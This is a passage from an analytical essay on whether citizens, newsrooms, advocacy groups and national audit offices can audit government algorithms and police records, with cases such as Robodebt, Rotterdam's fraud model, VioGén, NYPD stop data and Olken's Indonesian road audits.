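*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms, to examine the obstacles more closely. Difficulty getting data was among their most common complaints. One auditor from a civil society group said that companies and agencies usually admit only people who are willing to praise the technology. A journalist questioned the value of being admitted, saying that "inside access can actually be a trap" because an insider sees only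 part of the system. The journalist preferred to study a system's outputs, since those are what affect people.

The same team catalogued 390 tools for auditors, and 78% were free and open source. That figure is probably too high, since the team mostly found publicly advertised tools, but it suggests that the price of software keeps few people out. Only about a dozen of the tools gave auditors controlled access to an operator's data or models, and companies had built three quarters of those. Just over 40 helped auditors collect data for themselves, and most of these came from non-profits, academics and government agencies. Companies can respond to such collection by cutting off researchers' access, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated.

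To compare audits across sectors, Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences, and chose examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies. Many of the prominent academic papers were written with large technology companies, usually about those companies' own systems. Journalists' audits had the most impact, including changes to the systems and action by regulators. But the journalism examples came from two well-known outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, so they don't show what an ordinary local newsroom could do.

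Groups without authority of their own can rely on a court's. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, legal work by the non-profit Foxglove helped to reverse the algorithm that had set pupils' A-level grades and to halt another that sorted visa applications.

These samples can't measure how concentrated audit capacity is, because each draws on people already working in the field or on finished audits and so misses everyone who gave up or never tried. Costanza-Chock and her colleagues also sought out professionals rather than community groups, and received only one response each from auditors in Africa, Asia and South America. Both the survey and the interviews predate much of the fall in AI prices, so cost might rank lower today.

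### Police departments as auditors of their own footage

Police departments have full access to their own video, but only a limited number have the resources to analyse it effectively, according to the Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two*. Supervisors who do random checks often review only a few videos a month.

Companies sell police departments software that analyses the sound from officers' cameras. In 2024, ProPublica reported that Truleo, a Chicago company, offered such software for around $50,000 a year and that about 30 departments were using it. Supervisors choose which behaviours the software flags, such as swearing, interrupting people or muting the camera. Truleo's price is about a twelfth of what the Los Angeles researchers paid their annotators, though those researchers asked more complex questions.

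A department that buys this software decides what happens to the results. Truleo's co-founder, Anthony Tassone, told ProPublica that the vast majority of its customers would not publish what the software found, because of pressure from police unions and their own management. Alameda, California, had released some findings. Seattle and Vallejo cancelled their contracts after unions objected. In Aurora, Colorado, the city's lawyers argued for a Truleo contract partly on the grounds that it would help the police comply more quickly with a court-approved reform agreement. Software whose findings the public can't see might therefore help a department get out of outside oversight.

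Audits by universities are not always made public. Washington State University's Complex Social Interactions Lab has about 50 student reviewers and had examined more than 30,000 hours of footage by 2024, over 40 times as much as the Los Angeles team. It worked with ten agencies for free, but confidentiality agreements prevented its director from naming all of them. The police in Pullman, Washington, cited the lab's analysis of 4,600 hours to claim that officers did not use more force against minority suspects, but gave no details of the study, so outsiders could not tell whether the analysis supported the claim.

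Larger studies have since become public, but in each case the police, or someone with power over them, wanted the study. A federal court approved the New York research, and a police commission backed the work in Los Angeles. According to UC Davis, two California departments gave the team that later studied New York's footage full access to 1.3 million videos, totaling more than 300,000 hours. At AssemblyAI's autumn 2026 prices, transcribing all of it with speaker labels would cost about $69,000. Many universities and some large charities could pay that, but they would also need the two departments to give them the videos.

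Newer software has not necessarily made large audits possible for outsiders either, because the OmniEye team shares its code only with police and public safety agencies.

### What national audit offices have done

A national audit office doesn't need permission to audit the government. It checks how the government spends money and whether policies work, and it reports to the legislature. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, has a legal right to records throughout central government and chooses what to audit.

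In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit drew up a list of basic requirements for government algorithms, because the government had none. It then checked nine algorithms against the list, and six failed. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the court chose algorithms that were in use, affected many people or businesses, or carried a high risk. The failure rate among these nine therefore can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms.

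An agency can evidently lack the capacity to audit a system it owns. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assessed passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the assessments were correct.

The auditors also found that the police did not check for bias in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely. This does not show whether the forecasts were biased. Finding out would require comparing them with good data on where crime happened, which is hard to get for the same reasons that New York's arrest statistics were hard to interpret.

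The minister responsible for digitisation promised to act at once. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with that promise. The Court could publish its concern and ask the minister to intervene, but it could not make the police test their system.

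Two years later, the office tried to cover all of central government by asking 70 organisations about their AI. They listed 433 systems they were using or had used, including 167 experiments. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and only 5% appeared in the public algorithm register, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). NL Times (2024) reports that the police were using 23 systems and the benefits agency UWV ten, while most organisations had no more than three. This broader survey relied on self-reporting, and the auditors warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

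The office's size helps explain the choice between checking a few systems closely and asking about all of them. The Algemene Rekenkamer's annual report, *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025* (2026), lists 313 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €48.9 million for the year. The office completed 95 investigations in 2025, so audits of algorithms share its staff and money with work on subjects from border checks to a shortage of family doctors. The office reports that ministers have followed 73% of its recommendations.

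Even members of parliament rely on this work. Barbara Kathmann, a Dutch MP interviewed for the annual report, said parliament lacked the capacity to investigate government cloud services as thoroughly as the office had.

Other countries' audit offices have made less progress. From May 2024 to December 2025, twelve of them, including those of France, Italy, Poland and Israel, worked together on the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) through EUROSAI, the European organisation of audit offices. They asked more than 92 questions about matters such as strategy, budgets and data to examine how well governments had prepared for AI, but they didn't test whether particular algorithms worked. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. Some offices couldn't get answers to all the questions, even though they were auditing their own governments.

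Audit offices may struggle to hire the people they need. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) notes that fewer than 1% of AI graduates in the United States take government jobs. In a survey of more than 60 audit offices, 90% planned to use AI in their own audits, according to INTOSAI Journal's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing*. That could save time reading invoices or contracts, but checking whether a welfare model discriminates takes different skills.

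Specialist inspectors can sometimes examine a system in more depth. In February 2026, inspectors from the Dutch justice ministry reported on the software that the probation service used in about 44,000 cases a year to predict whether people would reoffend. Since 2018 the service had swapped the formulas for convicted people and suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The software also handled drug use incorrectly, ignored serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases it underestimated the risk. The service has stopped using the software.

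Outside researchers had warned the ministry in 2020 that one of these algorithms might lead to ethnic profiling because it used postcodes. Knowing the algorithm's inputs was enough to raise that objection. Discovering the swapped formulas, a mistake that lasted about eight years, presumably required access to the software as the service was running it.

The inspectors were not fully independent, since they worked for the ministry responsible for the probation service. They still published findings that the service's director called "very confrontational". A formal tie to the audited body is a reason to examine an auditor's work more closely, but it doesn't prove the auditor will be lenient.

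### What outside groups can spend

The Dutch audit office's budget works out to about €515,000 for each of its 95 investigations. This average is crude, because some investigations were routine financial audits and others ended in short letters to parliament, but it is about 20 times Civio's €25,000 grant for following up the BOSCO ruling.

Outside groups also have costs that an official auditor largely avoids. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that the legal work needed to launch a single data-collection tool was "insane", and that programs for collecting data from websites "break all the time". Several interviewees wanted funders to pay for maintaining tools over many years. Otherwise, a group funded for one investigation may have to rebuild its software for the next.

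Some outsiders receive large grants, but the Los Angeles researchers got theirs from Arnold Ventures only after the police agreed to cooperate. Funders might reasonably prefer a team that can already get the data, in which case police permission helps determine who gets funded. A tenants' association without such an agreement would then have trouble raising money, and without money it would struggle to persuade the police that it could handle the footage safely.

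### Whether cost or permission is the main barrier

Who can carry out a large audit seems to depend more on permission than on cost, which mainly limits how much those auditors get done. Many organisations could now afford to transcribe police footage, but that doesn't give them a right to obtain it. In-house auditors rarely lack access, and the outsiders who have analysed the most police video got access through a department or a court. The Dutch audit office can demand records from any part of central government but has the staff to examine only a handful of algorithms closely.

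The two barriers are harder to separate when an agency charges for access. Requesters pay Ohio's video fees, but the legislature and the police set the amount. Cost is also the better explanation where outsiders can observe a system's outputs without permission, as journalists do with many websites, because what they mainly need is programmers and lawyers.

Premise 4 is partly right. The capacity to audit police footage is concentrated in police departments, the companies they hire and a few research teams, nearly all of which depend on the police for access. New York's court monitor is an important exception. Agencies share the capacity to audit welfare and justice algorithms with official auditors, who have strong rights to records and considerable independence. These auditors have found serious failures, but they examine few systems in depth and often can't order an agency to fix the problems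 they find.

Newsrooms and advocacy groups are more independent than most of these bodies, and they have prompted official action despite their smaller budgets. The Swedish case also shows how slow the process can be when one body does the analysis and another has the authority to act on it. Seven months passed between the newsrooms' report and the regulator's intervention, and the agency was free to keep using the model during that time.

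## What citizens and small organisations have managed to audit

The Swedish newsrooms had to analyse a statistical model to find out which groups it was flagging. Some harmful systems are much easier to check. In Australia, a welfare recipient with a year's payslips could show that the government was demanding money they didn't owe.

If people can find serious failures with one file, a table or a few dozen interviews, much less of government is beyond their reach than the pessimistic argument implies. Such findings don't disprove its premise that some failures show up only in bulk records, because they show only that other failures can be found without those records.

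### One person's payslips

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. The law tied benefits to a person's income in each fortnight, but the government checked reported income against annual figures from the tax office. If someone didn't supply other evidence, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's real fortnightly income.

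Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then has no income except benefits of A$550 a fortnight for the other 13. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. This person received the right amount. But averaging spreads the A$26,000 in wages over all 26 fortnights, which makes A$1,000 each. On that income the benefit would be

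550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100.

The system would therefore find an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demand A$5,850 from someone who owed nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many welfare recipients have irregular work or claim because they have just lost a job. As with some errors in BOSCO, the Spanish program for electricity discounts, the flaw was in the rule itself, so one well-documented case was enough to expose it.

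Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that income averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other recipients had no easy way to learn about them. In November 2019, in a case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for a recipient, Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The Federal Court judge who approved the settlement of a related class action found that the government had unlawfully raised at least A$1.7 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had doubted the method's legality before the scheme began.

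Amato's file could not have revealed those totals, because only the government could count the debts. Volunteers collected other people's stories on a website called #NotMyDebt, which showed that many others were in her position. People could see that the method was wrong without knowing the totals. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling because the people who understood the flaw had no power to make the government stop.

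### Three million stops in a table

Auditing bulk records can also be inexpensive if an agency has already put them in a table. The New York Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, had to sue the New York police department to get the records for *NYPD Vehicle Stops Data*, which covers 3,145,044 vehicle stops from 2022 to 2025. After that, the work was mostly counting, and an ordinary laptop can count three million rows in seconds.

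Officers searched Black drivers at roughly nine times the rate for white drivers, and Latino drivers at roughly six times the white rate. About 85% of the people they arrested were Black or Latino. White people made up 20% of the drivers stopped, but 37% of the city's drivers by the NYCLU's estimate.

That last comparison is the weakest, because nobody records who is driving in New York on a given day. The NYCLU used residents who commute by car as a substitute, which leaves out visitors, delivery drivers and anyone who drives only at weekends. The driver's race was also missing from 9% of the records, but even if all of those drivers were white, white people would account for only about 29% of stops. Comparing what happens to drivers after officers stop them doesn't depend on an estimate of who is driving.

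The table can't show whether a particular search was justified, or whether officers treated two drivers differently in the same circumstances. The analysis hasn't yet changed police practice. Searches, arrests and uses of force all rose by at least 60% between 2022 and 2025. The NYCLU is representing two Black drivers and a branch of the civil rights group NAACP in a lawsuit over vehicle searches. Such figures may have more influence in court than on a website.

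The How Many Stops Act made a second New York dataset public. Officers must now record each investigative encounter, including low-level ones, which takes about 30 seconds. The Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation that had campaigned for the law, examined 2.7 million encounters from July 2024 to June 2025 in *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*. It published its data and code, so sceptics can rerun the analysis.

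Almost 98% of the encounters were Level 1, in which an officer asks for information and needs no suspicion of a crime. Before the law, the department had to publish data only on stops, which make up about 1% of the total. The newly visible encounters included the largest racial gap:

| Type of encounter | Rate for Black residents compared with white residents | Share that officers started on their own initiative |
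|---|---|---|
| Level 1: request for information | nearly 3 times | 20% |
| Level 2: accusatory questions allowed | nearly 18 times | 91% |
| Level 3: stop | 11 times | 51% |

Officers have the most discretion in Level 2 encounters, so the Legal Defense Fund reasonably suspects bias. But these rates divide each group's encounters by its number of residents, and the mix of people on the street where an officer is working may differ from the mix of residents. The police also publish race separately from the other variables, so no one can check whether officers gave different reasons for approaching Black and white people.

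A more basic weakness is that officers report their own conduct. If an officer detains someone but records the stop as a Level 1 encounter, it is counted in the wrong column, and the error cannot be corrected using the table alone.

### Search logs from licence plate readers

Some monitoring systems keep records of their own users. Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that read licence plates and lets police departments search one another's cameras. The system logs each search, including the agency and the reason the officer typed. A search of the national network can appear in the logs of every department whose cameras it covered. If a large city refuses a public records request, an outsider can therefore learn about its searches from a small town that grants one.

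In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used a log from the police in Danville, Illinois, to identify more than 4,000 searches that officers across the country had apparently made for federal authorities or for immigration enforcement. That November the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported on 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies. Together, more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. The EFF also found that officers at over 80 agencies had typed slurs or stereotypes about Romani people when giving the reason for a search.

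Residents can find such entries in their own town's log with little more than a keyword search of a spreadsheet. These findings helped bring about some changes. Illinois officials investigated how outsiders were using the state's data, and the city of Evanston ended its contract with Flock. The company introduced filters to block searches whose stated reasons mentioned abortion or immigration in states that restrict those uses.

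One log entry records that in May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, giving as its reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said that deputies were worried about her safety. Case records that the EFF obtained months later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. Outsiders could find the search in the log, but they needed the case file to learn what the deputies were doing.

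Officers can defeat this kind of audit by typing only "investigation". The publicity and keyword filters give them a reason to do this, so a fall in the number of troubling entries would prove little. Flock also designs the logs, so it could remove the details that made these discoveries possible.

### Counting cameras from street photographs

When an agency publishes nothing, volunteers can sometimes collect the data themselves. For Amnesty International's *Decode Surveillance NYC*, more than 7,000 volunteers spent ten weeks in 2021 looking for surveillance cameras in Google's street photographs. Like the researchers who counted New York police cars in dashcam images, they collected information that the authorities could have published.

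Amnesty International's *Decode Surveillance NYC Methodology* (2022) describes how three volunteers examined each of 43,406 intersections and marked every camera they could see. Amnesty used the middle of the three counts, so if volunteers reported zero, one and four cameras, it recorded one. This limited the effect of anyone who mistook street lamps for cameras. The task required about 130,000 reviews, or fewer than 20 per volunteer.

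Of the 25,536 cameras counted, 22,133 were on buildings and 3,317 were on street lights, traffic signals or poles. The photographs don't show who owns a camera, so Amnesty treated those on buildings as probably private and those on street furniture as probably public. By that reasoning, 2,266 dome-shaped cameras on street furniture most likely belonged to the police or the transport department.

Amnesty then asked three of its most experienced volunteers to recount 104 intersections, and the project's leader settled their disagreements. The original volunteers had found only 24% to 46% of the cameras on buildings. At those rates, the true number on buildings at the intersections would be between 48,000 and 92,000. The estimated share of public cameras they had found was even less certain, at 23% to 100%. Amnesty published the lower, uncorrected count because the correction was so imprecise.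 The published count is therefore a poor estimate but a safe minimum, which may be more useful to a campaign group that expects the police to attack its figures.

Amnesty also found more stops and frisks in areas with more public cameras. This doesn't show that the cameras lead to stops, because the police might put both cameras and officers where they expect crime. When reporters asked about the findings, John Miller, a deputy police commissioner, defended the use of facial recognition. He said that victims of violent crime in the city were "overwhelmingly" people of colour and deserved a police response, according to Good Morning America. The camera count could not settle that dispute, because a photograph of a camera doesn't show what the police do with its recordings.

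A tenants' association could not easily copy Amnesty's project. Amnesty paid Google for access to the images and limited the survey to intersections partly to stay within its budget. It also made a training video and ran a forum for the volunteers. But a group concerned with one neighbourhood could walk around it and count the cameras, as the NYCLU's volunteers did in 1998.

### Interviews when the ministry refuses

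VioGén is a Spanish police system that estimates how much danger a woman faces from a violent partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form with 35 yes-or-no indicators, and the system adds up weighted points to produce a risk level, which helps determine what protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. In January 2022 the system held more than 670,000 cases, about 69,000 of them active.

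From 2018 the Spanish non-profit Eticas repeatedly offered the interior ministry a free, confidential audit of its risk-assessment system, VioGén. The ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. The ministry never granted a request for the data behind the system, so Eticas (2024) audited it from outside. Eticas interviewed 31 women by telephone, surveyed seven lawyers, read the developers' published research and analysed court records of women killed by partners or former partners.

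More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had to answer immediately after an assault, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Others found the questions ambiguous or had no idea what VioGén was. These accounts matter because the score's accuracy depends on the answers, and a table of scores would not show that a woman was in shock when she answered. However, the women came from a survivors' network in four regions, and Eticas acknowledges that its percentages don't describe all the women in the system.

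Eticas also learned from the developers' own research that they had chosen the cut-offs between risk levels partly to match the resources available for protection. A woman's official risk level therefore depends to some extent on police budgets as well as on her partner. This information was in a published thesis, so anyone could have found it without access to any cases.

The statistical part of the audit is less convincing. Of the roughly 475 killings between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén, only 126 involved a woman who had previously reported the man. This matters because VioGén can't assess someone who never goes to the police. But Eticas then counted the 71 of those 126 women who had no protection order as cases that VioGén had missed. Judges grant those orders, and the court records did not include VioGén's scores, so Eticas couldn't separate the system's mistakes from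 the judges' decisions.

Eticas also concluded that the system gives lower scores to women without children. Among the women who had reported the man, 48 of 100 mothers had received protection, compared with six of 21 women without children. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap that large at least one time in ten. The ministry could settle the question by releasing scores and outcomes without names.

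The system has since changed in ways that match some of the complaints. Eticas had criticised the lowest risk level, "unappreciated", which covered about 45% of active cases. The trade union federation CCOO (2025) reports that police rules dropped this level, and Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) said the rules would take effect on 1 July 2025. Women and lawyers had also told Eticas that the questions undervalued psychological abuse and stalking on social media. In December 2026 the acting interior minister announced new indicators that include digital harassment and economic control (RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026)). There is no direct evidence that the audit caused either change. The interior ministry drew up the latest revision after studying dozens of murders and attempted murders, according to Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos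 factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026).

Outsiders still struggle to get basic records. *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Spain's transparency council gave the interior ministry ten days to hand over the technical faults recorded in both versions of VioGén.

Eticas has since turned this approach into a general method. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes how local organisations can help choose the system, find people to interview and interpret the results. For an audit of RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, a prisoners' rights group arranged interviews with inmates and staff. The people whom RisCanvi scored knew the least about it. The paper also suggests that Europeans use their legal right to request their own data and pool what they receive. The pooled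 data could stand in for a full table that an agency refuses to release, although the people who take part may differ from those who don't.

### A fraud model from Rotterdam

Before it investigated the Swedish system, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent about two years sending more than 100 public records requests to European agencies so that it could examine how a welfare fraud model worked internally. Rotterdam eventually released its model and code. It also accidentally disclosed data on the people whose cases it had used to train the model. Lighthouse analysed the material with WIRED and several Dutch newsrooms, and WIRED published *Inside the Suspicion Machine* in March 2023.

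Rotterdam used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year, and investigated some of those with the highest scores. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. With a working copy, the reporters could invent a recipient, change one characteristic and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch could each raise the score. The reporters also found that the model was not much better at finding fraud than random selection.

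Interviews could not have produced these results, because recipients never saw their scores. Running the model took little computing power, so the audit mainly required two years of requests and the time of people who understood statistics. Changing one characteristic at a time shows how the model calculates a score, but it does not fully show what happens to real people, because their characteristics come in combinations and a caseworker decides what to do after the model flags someone.

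The investigation also came too late to stop the model, which Rotterdam had suspended in 2021 after the city's own audit office criticised it. Residents whom the model had flagged in earlier years could learn how it worked. But by the time a newsroom has spent two years on requests, the agency will often have replaced the system.

### What makes an agency abandon an algorithm

In several of these cases, the agency kept using its system despite good evidence against it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines what else it takes to get an algorithm abandoned. It studies 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business, using news reports, court documents and other public sources to build a timeline of each. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms.

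Large audits of an algorithm's outputs were among the most effective tools. Many organisations that restricted facial recognition cited a study that had found racial and gender gaps in commercial systems. But critics often couldn't run such an audit on a government system, because only officials could enter cases. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked around this by asking home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, which let them estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect people's care. A sample of that size is enough to estimate a citywide or statewide share to within about 3 percentage points, if the patients are typical.

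Publicity could work much faster than a lawsuit. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool that screened reports of child abuse, although the project had been running for four years. Court cases took years and could be expensive even when the flaw was cheap to find. In Idaho, where the American Civil Liberties Union won its injunction over disability support, the legal team worked more than 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts. Even at $100 an hour, the lawyers' time would have cost more than $200,000.

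Organising mattered most when a system affected people in one place. Tenants in a Brooklyn apartment complex worked with a legal group to oppose their landlord's plan for facial recognition, and protested on the pavement outside. British students demonstrated against the algorithm that had set their exam grades. They could object without knowing the error rate. Johnson and colleagues point out that a more accurate surveillance system might do more harm, so some objections would still hold even after a perfect audit result.

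The study can't show how often campaigns succeed. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public information, which probably exaggerates the importance of publicity, and few organisations explained why they had stopped using an algorithm. The researchers also counted an algorithm as abandoned if a single customer dropped it, so they included the police prediction program PredPol even though dozens of cities had contracts with its maker. Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm didn't reconsider the decisions it had already influenced.

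Many campaigns started late because nobody outside the agency knew that the algorithm existed. Pittsburgh tested predictive policing for more than a year before the public learned of it. Even officials may not recognise that their systems use algorithms. Research in Seattle found that the staff in charge of the city's surveillance law didn't regard any of its technologies as algorithmic, although several used machine learning.

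*An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit meant to help with this stage. The researchers first planned it for government employees, but a civil rights organisation persuaded them to design it for community organisers. It has a flowchart for working out whether a technology is an automated decision or surveillance system, a list of questions to ask officials about it, and an interactive demonstration of how facial recognition can fail. The questions cover errors, such as false matches, and the harm a system could do when it works as intended.

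Writing the toolkit for non-experts was difficult. Data scientists wanted precise descriptions of the methods, but community organisers found that language overwhelming. Katell and colleagues kept simplifying, and deliberately made the flowchart broad enough to include a decision process run in Excel. The toolkit could help a tenants' association prepare good questions about a new camera system for a council meeting. But it can't make the council answer them, and it gives the association no way to check whether the answers are true.

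### Which failures the cheap methods catch

The cheapest audits work best when the fault is in a written rule. Robodebt's critics needed only the rule and one case where it gave the wrong result. Large differences between groups are also easy to find once an agency releases a table that includes the relevant data. Interviews can reveal failures that happen before anyone enters data, such as a confusing questionnaire.

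Statistical models are harder to audit because an auditor needs scores and outcomes for many people, or at least a copy of the model. People may not know that a model has scored them. A claimant selected for review by a model gets an ordinary letter, and a woman whose risk score is too low may never learn her score. Premise 1 is therefore true of some important failures, but not of the rule that produced at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts.

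Cheap methods also miss conduct that officials record wrongly, even when millions of records are public. Finding New York's unreported stops required a random sample of police video, which the public could not have obtained without the court.

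## Does public accountability require that citizens can audit?

New Yorkers know roughly how often the police fail to report stops because a federal court approved a review of the footage by retired judges, and the court's monitor filed their findings. Ordinary residents could not have watched the footage themselves. Whether the review counts as public accountability depends on the fifth premise of the pessimistic argument, that public accountability requires checks independent of the audited body.

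Court monitors, audit offices and regulators check agencies on the public's behalf. The premise that accountability requires citizens to be able to audit does not settle whether this delegated oversight is enough. The universal reading requires that every citizen be able to audit. The delegated reading requires only that some body independent of the agency can. The responsive reading allows an official body to do the work, but requires that citizens can trigger an audit and check the result.

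### Two imaginary cities

In a hypothetical city, an audit office holds a copy of every police and welfare record. It has plenty of staff and a secure budget, can question any official, and reports to the council in private. Residents can't see the records or the reports. By Bovens's definition, the police are accountable, because they must answer to a forum that can judge them. But residents couldn't tell if the office's staff stopped working for a year, or whether the office had ever looked into the things that worry them.

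Suppose an open city publishes every decision, every line of code and every minute of police video, but nobody has the time or equipment to process it. Citizens would be allowed to audit the police but unable to do so. The people in the videos would lose their privacy without the police facing any questions.

| Reading of the premise | Sealed city | Open city |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: every citizen can audit | No | Permitted, but not able |
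| Delegated: an independent body can audit | Yes | No |
| Responsive: citizens can trigger an audit and check it | No | No |

The open city would be easier to fix. A charity could now transcribe and label 100,000 hours of the city's video for about $32,000, whereas residents of the sealed city would have to get the law changed.

The universal reading is too strict, because hardly anyone can audit a national treasury, and by that standard no government has ever been accountable for its spending. The delegated reading wrongly counts the sealed city as accountable. The responsive reading is the most plausible of the three because it counts neither city as accountable and doesn't require every resident to have statistical training.

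An office can be publicly accountable without showing the public raw video. It could publish its method and its labels, with identifying details removed, so that outsiders could redo the calculations. Someone would still have to check the labels, and a second body with access to the video could do this by reviewing 100 random cases. If it found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 3%.

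The resource barrier matters more if accountability requires that every citizen be able to audit, because the price of annotation and compute is then decisive. If it instead requires that citizens be able to make an auditor act, they mainly need legal rights and an auditor with enough staff.

### Routine inspection and complaints

The US Congress appears to do little direct monitoring of government agencies, but *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argues that it may still control them, because oversight can take two forms. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and investigates when they do. Fire alarm oversight takes Congress less work because other people do the watching, and the threat of a complaint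 may deter agencies from misbehaving. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still includes both terms in its oversight manual.

People who complain usually have a stake in the outcome, so Congress can't simply believe them. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, explains that a complaint is more credible if it takes time or money to make, if the complainant would suffer for lying, or if Congress knows that the complainant shares its goals. Organised groups have an advantage because they already understand the agency's proposals and have a reputation to protect, while an unorganised group must first spend time or money to find out what a proposal would do. In a dispute over police cameras, a police union would probably have the same advantage over a tenants' association.

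A more basic weakness of complaints is that some harms are invisible in any single case. Suppose a welfare model selects 5% of claimants in Group A for review and 10% in Group B, although the two groups make mistakes equally often. With 10,000 claimants in each group, 500 people in Group A and 1,000 in Group B receive review letters. A recipient in Group B cannot tell whether their letter is one of the extra 500.

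The group that complains more might even be the one the model treats better. If 4% of the people selected in Group A complain but only 1% in Group B do, perhaps because more people in Group B fear losing their benefits, the agency receives 20 complaints from Group A and ten from Group B. An overseer who relied on complaints would conclude that the model was harder on Group A. A random audit of about 430 claimants from each group would probably reveal the real gap.

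New York's unreported stops are similar, because someone who is stopped has little reason to know that the officer never filed a report. Complaints work better when each victim can see the harm, as people could when Robodebt sent them false debt notices.

### An experiment with village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested government audits against citizen participation in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using money from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than the average village's annual budget. An elected team in each village bought the materials, hired the workers and explained its spending at three public meetings.

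Olken chose some villages at random and told them before construction that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

In a separate random draw, a third of the villages received 300 or 500 invitations to each of the three spending meetings. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided who got one. Another third received the invitations with an anonymous comment form attached. Staff collected the forms in sealed boxes and read out a summary.

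To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material the builders had used. The research team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Even honest builders lose some sand and gravel, so the team built four short test roads to measure normal losses. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

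| What the village received | Missing spending without it | Missing spending with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of a government audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |
| Invitations and forms, sent through schools | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Invitations and forms, sent through neighbourhood heads | 25.2% | 27.8% |

The comparison groups differ because the audit and participation experiments overlapped. Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, although the estimates range from about five to nine depending on the method. The average effects of the invitations and the forms were too small to distinguish from zero.

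The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40%, and nearly all of the newcomers were ordinary villagers. But the share of meetings that discussed possible corruption rose by only 2.7 percentage points. Adding the forms made meetings 1.5 percentage points more likely to take serious action, such as demanding money back.

Participation did so little partly because villagers had more incentive to watch some kinds of spending than others. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but didn't reduce missing spending on materials, which made up most of the cost. Workers who had lost wages had a personal reason to speak up. Thin gravel harms everyone in the village a little, so each person can leave the complaint to somebody else, which economists call free-riding. The effect on wages was also smaller where more of the workers came from outside the village and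 so couldn't attend the meetings.

Olken thinks incentives mattered more than information, because villagers' suspicions of corruption matched inflated prices for materials better than missing wages. But their suspicions did not match missing quantities, which accounted for nearly all the missing money. Villagers may have been unable to tell how much gravel lay under the road without digging it up.

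Local leaders also influenced who took part. When neighbourhood heads rather than schools handed out the comment forms, the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing. The heads had probably given the forms to their supporters. The forms sent through schools appeared to work, but this finding is less certain than the audit result because it comes from only part of the sample.

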